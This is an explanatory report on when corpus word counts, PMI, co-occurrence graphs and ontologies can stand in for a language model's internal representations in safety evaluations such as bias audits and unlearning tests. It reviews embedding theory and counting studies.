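# When external proxies of model internals can be trusted in safety evaluations

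## What an external proxy is and what it stands in for

An external proxy is a structure outside a language model that an evaluator uses instead of measuring the model's internals. It may be a count of words in the model's training text, a network linking words that occur together, or a set of human-made categories.

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a model associates a certain disease too strongly with one ethnic group. An evaluator can count how often the disease's name appears near the group's name in the training text. A disproportionately high count suggests that the model makes too strong an association. The count is an external proxy because it measures the training text rather than the model. Whether it is a good guide to the model depends on what happens during training and inside the network.

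### Text, activations and mechanisms

*Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. After "so long and thanks for", it should give "all" a high probability and "of" a low one. In practice, models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A modern model does this with a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers called parameters. Most parameters are "weights", and people often use that word for the whole set. Developers set the parameters in pretraining by running the network over an enormous body of text, the training corpus, and adjusting them to better predict each next token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

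Many developers keep their training corpora private. *The Pile* (2021) describes a public corpus of about 800 gigabytes of text, including medical papers, legal documents, computer code and film subtitles. Researchers can train a model on this corpus alone and then count anything in it, so work on proxies often uses it.

When a trained model processes a sentence, it turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates that list layer by layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes the list as a shared channel that each layer reads from and adds its output to. The final state of the list determines the probabilities for the next token. Activations change with every input, unlike the model's parameters, which stay the same.

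A representation is the pattern of activations by which a model encodes a word, fact or concept. Some concepts seem to correspond to a single direction in activation space, though Barez and colleagues also list evidence of concepts that do not. A mechanism is the internal computation that produces a given output. A model might have a representation of France and a mechanism that uses it to produce the word "Paris" when a prompt asks for the capital. Researchers often describe a mechanism as a circuit, meaning a subset of the network's components and the connections between them.

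There is reason to expect word statistics to reflect some of what a language model has learned. According to the distributional hypothesis, a theory from the 1950s, words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a reader who doesn't know the word "difficult" but sees it near mentions of steep hills and decisions, where "hard" also appears, and can infer its meaning. A network that learns only by predicting words has the same kind of evidence. It can also learn category facts this way, such as that roses and dahlias are flowers, so human-built categories may resemble something the model has learned.

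### Three families of proxy

The simplest external proxies are counts. For *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) searched *The Pile* for the names of 89 diseases and for terms denoting six racial or ethnic groups and three gender groups. For each pair of disease and group, they recorded a co-occurrence count, which is the number of times the two appeared within 50, 100 or 250 tokens of each other. The result depends on the window and the search terms. A wide window picks up terms that are near each other by chance, and a search for "white" as a racial term also finds white blood cells. The team tried software that separates such senses but gave it up because it was too slow for a corpus of this size.

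The safety use here is a bias audit, in which an auditor looks for diseases whose counts are skewed towards one group and compares the skew with the disease's real prevalence. *The Pile* includes a small audit of this kind, with tables of the adjectives and adverbs most skewed towards each demographic group.

Raw counts favour common words, which appear near everything. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, corrects for this by comparing the observed count with the count that chance would give. Church and Hanks (1990), in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, are the usual reference for its application to pairs of words. For words A and B,

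PMI(A, B) = ln [ P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)) ]

where P(A) is the share of text windows that contain A, and P(A and B) the share that contain both. Take a corpus of 1,000,000 windows, with A in 10,000 of them, B in 5,000 and both together in 500. If the two words were independent, the expected share of windows with both would be 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.00005, or 50 windows. The observed figure is ten times that, so the PMI is ln 10, about 2.3. A PMI of zero means that the words meet exactly as often as chance predicts, and a negative value means less often. Many texts use logarithms to base 2, which would give 3.3 for the same pair. The choice of base changes the scale and leaves the ranking alone.

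PMI is known to be biased toward rare words. *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)*, a textbook appendix, works through a small table of Wikipedia counts in which "information" and "data" co-occur 3,982 times but score only 0.09 in base 2, because both words are frequent throughout the table. "Strawberry" and "sugar" co-occur 19 times and score 5.51. That high score is reasonable, but it rests on only 19 windows, and for even rarer words a single chance co-occurrence can produce a higher score. Negative scores are even less reliable. If two words each have a probability of one in a million, the probability that they co-occur by chance is one in a trillion, and only a very large corpus could show that they co-occur less often than that. Analysts therefore often replace negative values with zero and add a small constant to every count to lower the scores of rare pairs.

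The second family, co-occurrence graphs, links many such pairs together. Each word is a node, and the weight of the edge between two nodes is their count or PMI. With the appendix's figures, "cherry" has edges to "pie" (4.38) and "sugar" (3.30), and "strawberry" has edges to the same two words. "Digital" and "information" connect through "computer" and "data". No path with positive weights joins the fruit words to the computing words. "Cherry" and "strawberry" are therefore close in the graph, although the table contains no count for that pair. Static word embeddings, such as those from word2vec and GloVe, compress the same kind of information into one fixed vector per word. One version of word2vec in effect factorises a table of PMI scores.

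A developer might use a co-occurrence graph to remove hazardous text before pretraining. The developer starts with the names of a few nerve agents and follows the strongest edges to precursors, equipment and laboratory techniques missing from the original keyword list. The developer then removes the documents in which these terms cluster, assuming that the groups of terms linked in the graph match the knowledge a model would assemble from the text.

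The third family is ontologies, which people build by hand. WordNet, a lexical database from Princeton University, groups synonyms and connects the groups with relations such as "is a kind of" (a dog is a kind of canine, and a canine is a kind of carnivore). A taxonomy of harms for safety testers is similar, with "chemical weapons" under "weapons" and perhaps separate branches below it for obtaining materials and for production. A knowledge graph stores individual facts in the same style, for example that Paris is the capital of France. All three count as ontologies here.

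The use of knowledge graphs in safety evaluations is clearest in tests of unlearning, the attempt to make a trained model lose a particular fact. Suppose a developer has tried to remove the fact that a certain person lives in Lyon. A knowledge graph supplies related facts, such as the city of the person's employer, so the tester can ask about those as well as the deleted fact. If the model connects the deleted fact to different facts than the graph does, the test may miss a way to recover it.

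In practice, a proxy can draw on more than one family. Chen and colleagues took their disease keywords from two human-built medical vocabularies, MeSH and SNOMED CT, so their counts omit any terms missing from those vocabularies.

The word "proxy" has a second meaning in this field. Interpretability researchers train small, more readable networks, such as sparse autoencoders, to reproduce a model's activations, and study those networks in place of the model. Barez and colleagues discuss how faithful these networks are, which they call the proxy fidelity problem. Such networks are at least based on the model's activations, whereas an external proxy can exist even if no one has ever run the model.

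### Why evaluators use them

The most common reason for using an external proxy is lack of access to the model's internals. Many developers sell the use of their models through an online interface but don't release the weights. Chen and colleagues left out all models of this kind because most providers release neither the weights nor the logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its next-token probabilities. An outsider can still use word counts to draw conclusions about what such a model has learned.

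The training corpus is usually secret as well. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) counts how often disease names and demographic terms appear within 100 words of each other, and compares those counts with the patients GPT-4 described when asked to write a case of each disease. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training corpus, so counts from other text stand in for the corpus, which in turn stands in for the model. Counts from one corpus may reveal very little about another. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) found that counts of clinical jargon in Dolma, a public pretraining corpus, had a correlation of only 0.15 with counts of the same jargon in a collection of real hospital notes.

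External proxies are also much faster to produce than internal analyses, so they can cover more concepts. The *Cross-Care* counts cover 801 pairs of disease and group, and a single 64-core machine produced them in runs of about three days. According to Barez and colleagues, most current methods for finding circuits explain how a model came to produce one specific token, and they take researchers' time as well as computing. Nobody could apply them to every entry in WordNet, which has more than 100,000 groups of synonyms. A proxy can at least help researchers choose a few dozen concepts to analyze internally.

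Some decisions come before the model exists. A developer choosing which documents to leave out of pretraining has no activations to examine unless they train smaller trial models. Without them, the proxy is the only evidence available, rather than an easier alternative to measuring the model's internals.

### Probes and interventions

When evaluators have access to a model's internals, they can check a proxy against them. One way is to train a probe, a simple model that predicts a property from another model's activations. To test whether a network encodes the sentiment of a review, a researcher could run the network on a few thousand reviews, record the activations at one layer, and fit a simple function, usually a linear one, that predicts "positive" or "negative" from them. If the function also works on reviews it has not seen, the activations contain information about sentiment. The function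 has to be simple because a powerful one could compute the answer itself, and researchers run control tests to guard against this. Even a successful probe may recover something that was already in the input. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) points out that co-occurrence statistics contain a rough linear model of things such as gender and the relation between countries and capitals. It proposes calling a model of the world "learned" only if no equally simple function can extract it directly from the input.

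An intervention is a deliberate change to a model's activations or weights, made to test whether the output changes as predicted. Li and colleagues take as their model case a 2017 experiment by Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever, who had trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. They found a single neuron (one number among the activations) that tracked the sentiment of the text. When they fixed this neuron at zero, the network wrote negative reviews, and when they fixed it at one, it wrote positive ones. This showed that changing the neuron's value changed the text, whereas the earlier, probe-like finding had shown only that the value was correlated with sentiment. Other interventions switch off a component, add a chosen direction to the activations, or copy activations from one input into the processing of another (an interchange intervention).

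### Four claims a proxy can support

People who use a proxy often say it shows what a model "has learned". That phrase covers at least four claims, and each has its own test.

| Claim | What the proxy predicts | Direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Output claim | What the model says | Prompt the model and record its answers or probabilities |
| Encoding claim | What can be read from the activations | Train a probe |
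| Use claim | What the model's computation relies on | Intervene on the activations |
| Change claim | What happens when someone edits, fine-tunes or retrains the model | Make the change and test again |

(To fine-tune a model is to train it further on a smaller, chosen set of text.)

In the PMI example, word A could be the name of a disease and word B the name of an ethnic group, with the two co-occurring ten times as often as chance predicts. The output claim would then be that the model will favour this group in sentences about the disease. Chen and colleagues tested claims of this type with ten sentence templates, along the lines of "[disease] patients are usually [group] in America", and ranked the groups by the model's average score for each.

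Even this claim needs checking case by case. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, models explained medical jargon more accurately the more often it appeared near its meaning in the corpus, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.72. By contrast, *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) found that corpus frequency often failed to match model behavior. It compares word frequencies for different patient groups with the probabilities from ClinicalBERT, a model trained on hospital notes. In 7 of 12 comparisons, the word was more frequent for one group in the corpus but more probable for the other in the model. "Refused", for example, was more frequent for Black patients in the corpus, but the model gave it a lower probability for them. The two results concern different tasks and rather different models, so they do not contradict each other,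 but neither could safely have been inferred from the other.

Even if the output claim holds for the disease, the encoding claim may fail. Li and colleagues observe that a lookup table of move sequences could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe, but that it would be unhelpful to say such a program has a model of the game. Similarly, a network might correctly complete a memorised sentence about the disease, while its activations for the disease's name in an ordinary patient record contain nothing about the group that a probe could read.

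A probe may also find information about the group in those activations that the model does not use. Li and colleagues imagine activations with two parts, the first of which contains a model of the world, while the rest of the network uses only the second. If the layers that determine the treatment don't use the part that encodes the group, an auditor who relied only on the probe would report a bias in treatment advice that does not exist.

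Suppose instead that researchers suppress the direction for the group and the treatment advice changes, which confirms the use claim. The developer then deletes 450 of the 500 windows containing both words, which reduces their co-occurrence to roughly chance level, and retrains the model. The change claim is that the link in the model will weaken to match. It might not, because the new model could learn the same association from passages that never name the group. Editing a finished model has a similar problem. Barez and colleagues stress that finding a mechanism and confirming its causal role does not automatically give control over the behaviour. One reason is the hydra effect, in which other components compensate for one that researchers have switched off.

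The four claims are not strictly ordered. A developer could retrain a model on altered text and see the output change just as the counts predicted, without knowing the mechanism. A result that supports one claim is not enough to establish another. A divergence is a case where the proxy predicts one thing about the internals and a direct test finds something else.

The safety uses depend on different claims. A bias audit of a fixed set of prompts needs only the output claim, which anyone who can query the model can check. A test of unlearning needs more, since a model may stop stating a fact and still encode it. The removal of hazardous text depends on the change claim, which the developer can test on the full-sized model only after paying to train it.

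## Theory: when word statistics fix the geometry of representations

An evaluator who uses word counts to support a claim about what a model encodes assumes that training makes the model's representations reflect those counts. Researchers have proved a version of this assumption for static word embeddings. The proofs show which statistics matter, and the count for a single pair of words is often a poor substitute.

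### What word2vec learns

The best-known way of training word2vec, skip-gram with negative sampling, gives each word two vectors: a word vector, and a context vector for when it appears as another word's neighbour. For every real pair of neighbouring words in the text, the program draws k random pairs. It adjusts the vectors so that the dot product of word vector and context vector (the sum of the products of their matching numbers) is high for real pairs and low for random ones. *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) proved that this procedure leads to PMI, even though PMI appears nowhere in it.

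Their argument looks at one pair of words at a time. Suppose the pair occurs n times and chance would give c occurrences. Training maximises

n × ln σ(x) + k × c × ln σ(−x)

where x is the dot product and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) converts it into a probability that the pair is real. At the maximum, the odds that the pair is real, σ(x) / (1 − σ(x)), equal n / (k × c). Those odds are also equal to exp(x), so

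x = ln(n / c) − ln k = PMI − ln k

A pair that co-occurs 500 times where chance predicts 50 has a PMI of 2.30. With k = 5, its dot product should settle at 2.30 − 1.61 = 0.69. The shift of 1.61 is the same for all pairs, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

The result is exact only if the vectors are long enough for every dot product to take its own value independently of the others. Real embeddings have a few hundred numbers per word and vocabularies of many thousands of words, so they can only approximate the result, and training gives more weight to frequent pairs than to rare ones. An auditor interested in a rare disease should therefore expect its PMI scores to be among the less accurately stored. Levy and Goldberg trained word2vec on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and compared its score on the training objective with the best possible score. With k = 1, the gap was 31.4% for vectors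 of 100 numbers and 7.4% for vectors of 1,000.

The statistic also depends on the training objective. *To Know by the Company Words Keep* (Williams and Heidenreich, 2022) proves that the original version of skip-gram factorises the logarithm of a conditional probability, the chance of seeing the context word given the first word. This version uses a softmax, the function that language models use to turn scores into next-token probabilities. Two word pairs can have the same PMI and very different conditional probabilities. If word A appears in 10,000 windows and word B shares 500 of them, the conditional probability of B is 0.05. A word ten times as common as B, with the same PMI, would share 5,000 windows and have a conditional probability of 0.5. PMI is a natural proxy for one kind of word2vec, but that is not by itself a reason to prefer it for a language model.

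### From a table of counts to a shape

Knowing the dot products does not immediately reveal how the vectors are arranged. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, work this out using a slightly different table, the normalised co-occurrence matrix:

M(i, j) = [P(i and j) − P(i) × P(j)] / ½ [P(i and j) + P(i) × P(j)]

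Like PMI, M is zero when two words meet exactly as often as chance predicts. Unlike PMI, it always stays between −2 and 2. Both depend only on the co-occurrence ratio, the observed probability divided by the probability expected by chance:

| Co-occurrence ratio | PMI | M |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.67 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 1.64 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 1.96 |

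The two measures agree closely near chance but differ for strong associations, which are often the ones an auditor is looking for. Both rank individual pairs in the same order. But M gives much less weight to extreme pairs, many of which involve rare words with unreliable counts, and this makes M easier to approximate with short vectors.

An eigenvector of M is a list of scores, one for each word, that changes only in scale when multiplied by M. The scaling factor is its eigenvalue. For example, one eigenvector might give high scores to winter words and low scores to summer words. In earlier work from 2025, Karkada and other colleagues showed that training a close relative of word2vec amounts to finding the eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues. Each word's first coordinate is its score on the first eigenvector multiplied by the square root of that eigenvector's eigenvalue. The second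 coordinate comes from the second eigenvector in the same way, and so on for the rest of the vector. These coordinates are the embedding's principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most.

Every coordinate therefore depends on the whole matrix. Anyone who has it can compute the embedding without training, as Karkada and colleagues did for their word embeddings.

### Why the months form a circle

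Researchers had already found that language models arrange the months of the year in a circle. To explain this, Karkada and colleagues assume that the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the interval between them. January and February should then have the same value of M as June and July, or December and January. C(d) denotes the value of M for two months that are d months apart.

Each row of the 12-by-12 table for the months is now the row above it moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. This makes the table a circulant matrix, whose eigenvectors are always waves.

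We can see why by giving each month a score that follows a cosine wave with one cycle per year, and multiplying the table by these scores. April's new score is a weighted sum of all the months' scores. March and May are both one month from April, so both have weight C(1). Because cos(θ − 30°) + cos(θ + 30°) = 2 cos 30° × cos θ, their scores add up to a fixed multiple of April's own score. The same happens with February and June, with a different multiple, and with each further pair. April's new score is therefore its old score times a constant, which is the same for every month because every month has the same intervals around it. This means the cosine wave is an eigenvector, and its eigenvalue is the sum of C(d) × cos(30° × d) over all twelve months.

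A sine wave with the same period works equally well and has the same eigenvalue, λ. Together the two waves give month number m the coordinates

(√λ cos(30° × m), √λ sin(30° × m))

up to a constant. These are points on a circle, 30 degrees apart and in calendar order, with April directly opposite October.

Faster waves are also eigenvectors. A wave with two cycles per year produces a second circle, which the months go round twice. In Wikipedia, C(d) falls smoothly as the interval grows, so the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues. A plot of the top two components shows a circle, and the third component bends it into a saddle. For historical years, which don't repeat in a cycle, similar mathematics gives an open, rippled curve.

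Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, measured this in a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia. The interval alone explained 87% of the variation in the months' co-occurrence values. The average cosine similarity between the predicted and actual positions was 0.96 (1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.35 when the month labels were shuffled. The researchers filtered out the verb "may", which left 3,129 of the word's 19,115 occurrences. Without the filter, the similarity was 0.90.

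Karkada and colleagues also tested a large language model, Google's Gemma 2 2B, which has two billion parameters. They completed the sentence "The month of the year is" with each month and recorded the activations at the last token. The activations for the months lay in order around a circle, and the similarities between them followed the predicted pattern. The evidence for this match is a side-by-side comparison of plots, which is weaker than the numerical results for word embeddings.

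Those plots also show two differences that could not have been predicted from counts of whole words. Gemma splits numbers into digits, so 1735 and 1835 produced similar activations, although the theory puts them a century apart. For US states, the largest component in Gemma separated two-token names, such as New York, from one-token names, and the team left it out of their comparison with the map. Gemma's representations also adapt to context, which static embeddings cannot do. When the team gave Gemma only the word "May", the month's position was distorted in every layer, but the distortion faded when they gave it the full sentence.

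### Deleting the co-occurrences

If the months form a circle because of how often they appear together, removing those co-occurrences should destroy the circle. Karkada and colleagues tested this on English Wikipedia, with a corpus of 2.72 billion words and a vocabulary of 25,000. They set the co-occurrence of each pair of months to the level that chance predicts, which made the entries for those pairs in M zero, and left all other entries unchanged. They describe this as removing every sentence in which two months co-occur, but deleting the actual sentences would have been a slightly harsher test, since those sentences also link the months to other words.

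In a 1,000-dimensional embedding, the months (leaving out May) still formed a circle in the right order, and the similarities between them closely matched the co-occurrence values the team had deleted.

An embedding with as many dimensions as there are words can reproduce the table almost entry by entry, including the new zeros. A smaller one can capture only the strongest patterns in the table as a whole, and the seasons are one of those patterns. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" appears more often near "August". Words like these place the months in order even if no two months ever appear near each other.

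The mathematical version of this argument treats the time of year as a latent variable, meaning a hidden quantity that influences many words at once. Each seasonal word i has a peak time t(i) and becomes more likely as that time approaches. If the words are otherwise independent, averaging over the year gives

P(i and j) = P(i) × P(j) × [1 + K(t(i) − t(j))]

where K depends only on the gap between the two peaks. The interval rule that the calendar example assumed now follows from the model. So does the robustness. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the deletion changes only the 144 entries for the months. With enough seasonal words, the effect of the deletion on the leading eigenvectors becomes negligible.

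To check this explanation, the team built a much smaller table of only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with the months' own co-occurrences removed. The months still formed a circle. When the team replaced the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in no clear order. The reconstruction improved with larger sets of helper words, and seasonal words worked better than random ones.

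Karkada and colleagues cite a precedent in word analogies, a 2020 study by Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos. In that study, embeddings could still complete "king is to queen as man is to woman" after all sentences containing a pair of words from the analogy were removed.

This is a serious problem for a proxy that counts a single pair of words. After the edit, the PMI of January and February is exactly zero, so an auditor who looked only at that number would conclude that the embedding does not relate them, but the embedding places them side by side. The proxy fails on the encoding claim and on a simple form of the change claim, because removing the co-occurrences and recomputing the embedding did not remove the relationship. A developer who deletes every passage that names both a chemical and its use as a weapon could have the same problem if many other words still connect the two.

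How far this extends beyond calendars depends on how many other words carry the same information. Thousands of words vary with the seasons, but very few vary with the home town of a particular private person. For an isolated fact like that, the direct count may be nearly all the evidence in the corpus. The number-word test supports this reading, though neither it nor the main experiment involved retraining a language model.

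### Words that share contexts

Linguists say two words have a first-order association if they appear together, like "boat" and "dock". They have a second-order association if they appear in similar contexts, like "boat" and "ship", which may rarely share a sentence. The PMI of a pair measures only first-order association. In a co-occurrence graph, second-order association appears as shared neighbours, as with "cherry" and "strawberry".

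Apsel and Jones (2025), in *Decomposing Implicit Bias in Distributional Semantic Models*, measured how much the difference between first-order and second-order statistics matters for bias. They took ten associations that a 2017 study had found in GloVe embeddings, such as the one between men's names and career words, and calculated each in both ways from 67 million words of web text. The first-order scores used PMI with negative values set to zero, and the second-order scores compared the strongest neighbours of each word. Nine of the ten associations were statistically significant in the first-order scores and five in the second-order scores.

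A direct count would therefore have caught most of these biases. The exception is that GloVe associates mental illness, more than physical illness, with words for "temporary" rather than "permanent". The first-order effect size was 0.34 (not significant), while the second-order effect size was 1.71, the largest of all twenty results. Both kinds of illness appeared more often near words for "permanent", and only the shared contexts distinguished them.

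The two measures can give an auditor opposite results from the same corpus. In the largest test of racial bias, with 39 names in each group, typically Black names appeared near pleasant words more than near unpleasant ones. But when measured by shared contexts, the same names were closer to the unpleasant words.

The exact numbers warrant caution because Apsel and Jones tuned the second-order measure by hand, the mental illness test has only six words in each group, and the text is similar but not identical to GloVe's training text. Still, an audit based on direct counts would probably have missed the association, which is present in GloVe but nearly absent from those counts.

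### Chords and stars

The calendar is one example of a more general rule, which Storan and colleagues set out. Shifting the calendar is a symmetry of the months' statistics: if both months move forward by three, their co-occurrence stays the same. A set of such moves that can be combined and undone is called a group. The condition on the statistics is

M(g·x, g·y) = M(x, y)

for every pair of words x and y and every move g in the group. When this holds, the authors prove, the coordinates of the embedding come from the group's irreducible representations, which are the basic building blocks for describing the group with matrices. For the calendar these are the sine and cosine waves. Other groups have their own equivalents, and the corpus determines only which of them are strongest.

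The second example is music. The 24 major and minor chords have two kinds of symmetry: transposition, which moves every chord up or down by the same amount, and inversion, which swaps major and minor. In 371 Bach chorales, these symmetries explained 82% of the variation in how chords co-occur. The theory predicts two interleaved circles, one for major chords and one for minor, and the predicted positions matched the embedding with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. The chords followed the order of the circle of fifths, a diagram of related keys that music students learn.

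The third example involves large language models directly. Earlier in 2026, Aleksandr Berdnikov and Yevgeny Liokumovich had found that models represent 188 stars and constellations on a sphere that matches their positions in the sky. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects, the theory predicts this sphere and finer patterns called spherical harmonics, the equivalent of waves on a sphere. Storan and colleagues found the predicted sequence of patterns in five of the seven models they examined. In Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, the objects' positions matched the simplest pattern with an average cosine similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.12 for shuffled labels. GPT-OSS-120B showed very little of the structure, and the theory doesn't explain why.

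The correlation in this example also depends heavily on the corpus. In 17 million words of Wikipedia, the correlation between how often star names co-occur and how close the stars are in the sky was 0.01, partly because words such as "peacock" and "mimosa" usually refer to something other than stars. In four old stargazing guides totaling only 131,000 words, it ranged from 0.22 to 0.45. An evaluator using the Wikipedia counts would have predicted that language models don't represent the stars' positions in the sky.

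The guides did better, but the team had selected them from 24 astronomy books because their statistics followed the sky, a choice that required already knowing what to look for. Embeddings from the guides matched the true positions with a similarity of 0.55, against 0.22 for shuffled labels. In simulations, a corpus 32 to 64 times as large would reach the level of Mistral Large 2. This makes it plausible that the model learned its map from similar text, though the team did not examine the model's training data.

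### From word embeddings to language models

These theorems all concern word embeddings, and Storan and colleagues state that applying them to a language model's activations "rests on an empirical premise". For the stars, they estimated the strength of each pattern in Mistral from the model's own activations because they had no counts from its training corpus. The result supports the claim that the activations have the predicted symmetry, but it is weaker evidence that an outsider could have worked out the geometry from text alone.

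Theory gives some reasons to expect a connection. Karkada and colleagues point to studies in which language models learned correlations between pairs of tokens before more complex ones, so later learning may build on these pairwise statistics. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives a theory for next-token prediction itself, in which concepts emerge as principal components of the training-data statistics, though it also relies on a simplified model.

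The results also apply only to certain groups of words. The researchers chose months, chords and stars because they have a clear symmetry, but most words an evaluator cares about, such as the names of diseases or weapons, have no obvious symmetry. Karkada and colleagues add that their theory does not explain the geometry of hierarchical categories, such as those in an ontology. The theory also does not cover how often a fact must appear before a language model forms a linear representation of it, which is a question for counting studies.

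Where a symmetry exists, the theory supports claims about what a model encodes. It explains, for instance, why a linear probe can recover a city's latitude from a model's activations, but it does not establish that the model uses that information. Neither team changed a language model's activations to see whether its answers changed, although Karkada and colleagues cite other work in which models appear to use circular representations for arithmetic. Gemma could have a perfect circle of months in its activations and still answer "What month comes after March?" by recalling a familiar phrase.

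## Counting studies: how well corpus frequencies predict outputs and representations

Counting studies test how often a fact must appear in the training text before a language model can state or represent it. Researchers choose models with public training corpora, count how often certain names or facts appear in them, and compare the counts with the models' answers or activations.

### How researchers count

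The fastest tools search for exact text. Infini-gram, a public index of several large corpora, sorts every position in a corpus by the text that follows it, so it can count any sequence of tokens in about thirty milliseconds. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (Nik Khah, 2026) describes several ways to misread the result. A curly quotation mark or a moved line break makes a different sequence, so the count is only a minimum. A 140-word paragraph usually returns zero even when the corpus holds many copies of the book it comes from, because the copies differ in formatting. An offline index also returns nothing, which looks the same as a true zero. Nik Khah therefore begins each batch of searches with the opening words of *Pride and Prejudice* and stops if they return zero.

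Other tools, such as What's in My Big Data? (WIMBD), count the documents that contain one or more chosen terms, so they can measure how often terms occur together. But developers cut long documents into fixed-length sequences before training, so two names at opposite ends of a document may never appear in the same sequence. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool that searches the training batches themselves. Counting about 10,000 terms in roughly two trillion tokens took about a day on 900 processors. For a fully trained model, the tool's counts correlated almost perfectly with WIMBD's (0.99), though WIMBD's were slightly higher. The main advantage of searching batches is that it shows what data a model had processed by any point in training.

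All of these tools match strings of characters, so they confuse different senses of a word, as when "white" in "white blood cells" counts as a race. *Diagnosing our datasets*, the study of clinical jargon, had the same problem with "CA", which can mean cancer or California. It corrects for this by having GPT-4o read up to 500 of the documents that contain both an abbreviation and its meaning. If only 100 of 500 documents used "CA" for cancer, the corrected count would be a fifth of the raw count. Frequency and accuracy had correlations of 0.56 to 0.72 with corrected counts, but only 0.44 to 0.66 with raw counts, so counting errors had made the relationship look weaker.

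String searches also miss mentions. A passage about the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, may call them "Buffalo" or "the team", but adding "Buffalo" to the search brings in passages about the city. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) avoided this by labelling the people, places and organisations in English Wikipedia, using hyperlinks and software that works out what each name or phrase refers to. More than 97% of the passages its search returned mentioned the right entity, while the figure for string searches fell as low as 27% as they returned more passages. Labelling 3.6 billion tokens took five days on eight high-end processors. At the same rate, two trillion tokens would take more than 500 times as long.

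### Frequency and factual recall

Counts predict factual recall fairly well on average. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) evaluated 38 models on more than 8,900 scholarly references. Parameter count and how much of the training data covered the topic together explained 60% of the variation in recall quality across 16 models from four families, and 74% to 94% within a single family. Because the fit is looser across families, evaluators should be careful about applying a relationship measured on one developer's models to another's.

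The effect of frequency can be very large. The models that Gottesman and colleagues trained on Wikipedia correctly answered 7.4% of the questions in a standard test of factual knowledge, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appeared together. Frequency also predicts some simpler behaviors, such as which verb tense a model uses with a given year, according to *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026).

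The abbreviation "AVSS" ("afebrile, vital signs stable") appears 10,766 times in a collection of hospital notes, but *Diagnosing our datasets* estimates that only 12 documents in Dolma use it with that meaning. Every model in the study except Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to explain it. A hospital that judged the models by how common the term is in its own records would have expected them to know it.

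Recall also depends on the name in the question. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked for the same facts using different names for the same person or thing. Pythia-12B, a model trained on *The Pile*, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym Jack Back. In 23.7% of cases in a preliminary test with this model, changing only the name changed whether the answer was correct. Small spelling changes mattered less than aliases and abbreviations. Accuracy rose both with the frequency of the particular name and with the frequency of the person or thing under all its names.

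Prompts with the less standard name sometimes produced more accurate answers. Pythia-12B gave the wrong sport for José García Castro but the right one for "Pepillo II", the same footballer. An unlearning test that used only the standard name could therefore lead evaluators to conclude that a model had lost a fact it still outputs when prompted with another name.

### Co-occurrence and linear representations

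Merullo and colleagues studied whether counts also predict what happens inside the model. They used 25 factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital, with 10,488 different subjects and objects. They excluded the relation between landmarks and continents from the main analysis because 74% of its answers were Antarctica.

For each relation, they tested how well a simple linear function could replace the model's own computation. Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", which the model completes with "trumpet". Let s be the activations for "Miles Davis" at a middle layer, and o the final activations from which the model produces its answer. If c is the rest of the prompt, then o = F(s, c), where F stands for all the layers in between. F is very complicated, but it may be possible to approximate it with one matrix W and one vector b:

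F(s, c) ≈ W s + b

This is called a linear relational embedding. To find W, the researchers measured how a small change in each number of s would change each number of o. The table of these rates of change is the Jacobian, ∂F/∂s. They averaged it over eight examples of the relation:

W = average of ∂F/∂s

b = average of [F(s, c) − (∂F/∂s) s]

The method resembles replacing a curve with its tangent. It is a demanding test because the same W and b have to work for every musician and instrument, not just the eight examples.

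The researchers judged each embedding mainly by its causality score. To make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, for example, they used W in reverse to calculate the change needed in s, then put the changed activations into the model. The score is the proportion of these edits that switch the prediction to the intended answer. Because it measures the effect of an intervention, a high score is stronger evidence than a successful probe.

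Causality scores had a correlation of 0.82 with the average number of times a relation's subjects and objects appeared together. The correlation was lower for the frequency of the subjects alone (0.66) and of the objects alone (0.59). Above a certain average count, relations nearly always scored more than 0.9:

| Model | Training corpus | Average co-occurrences per pair |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | Dolma | about 1,000 |
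| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | *The Pile* | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | Dolma | about 4,000 |

The team could also check the two OLMo models at eight points during training, from 41 billion tokens to the end. Relations that passed the threshold early also had high scores early, so the number of co-occurrences mattered more than the stage of training. The smaller OLMo model needed about four times as many co-occurrences as the larger one, but three models are too few to establish how the threshold depends on size.

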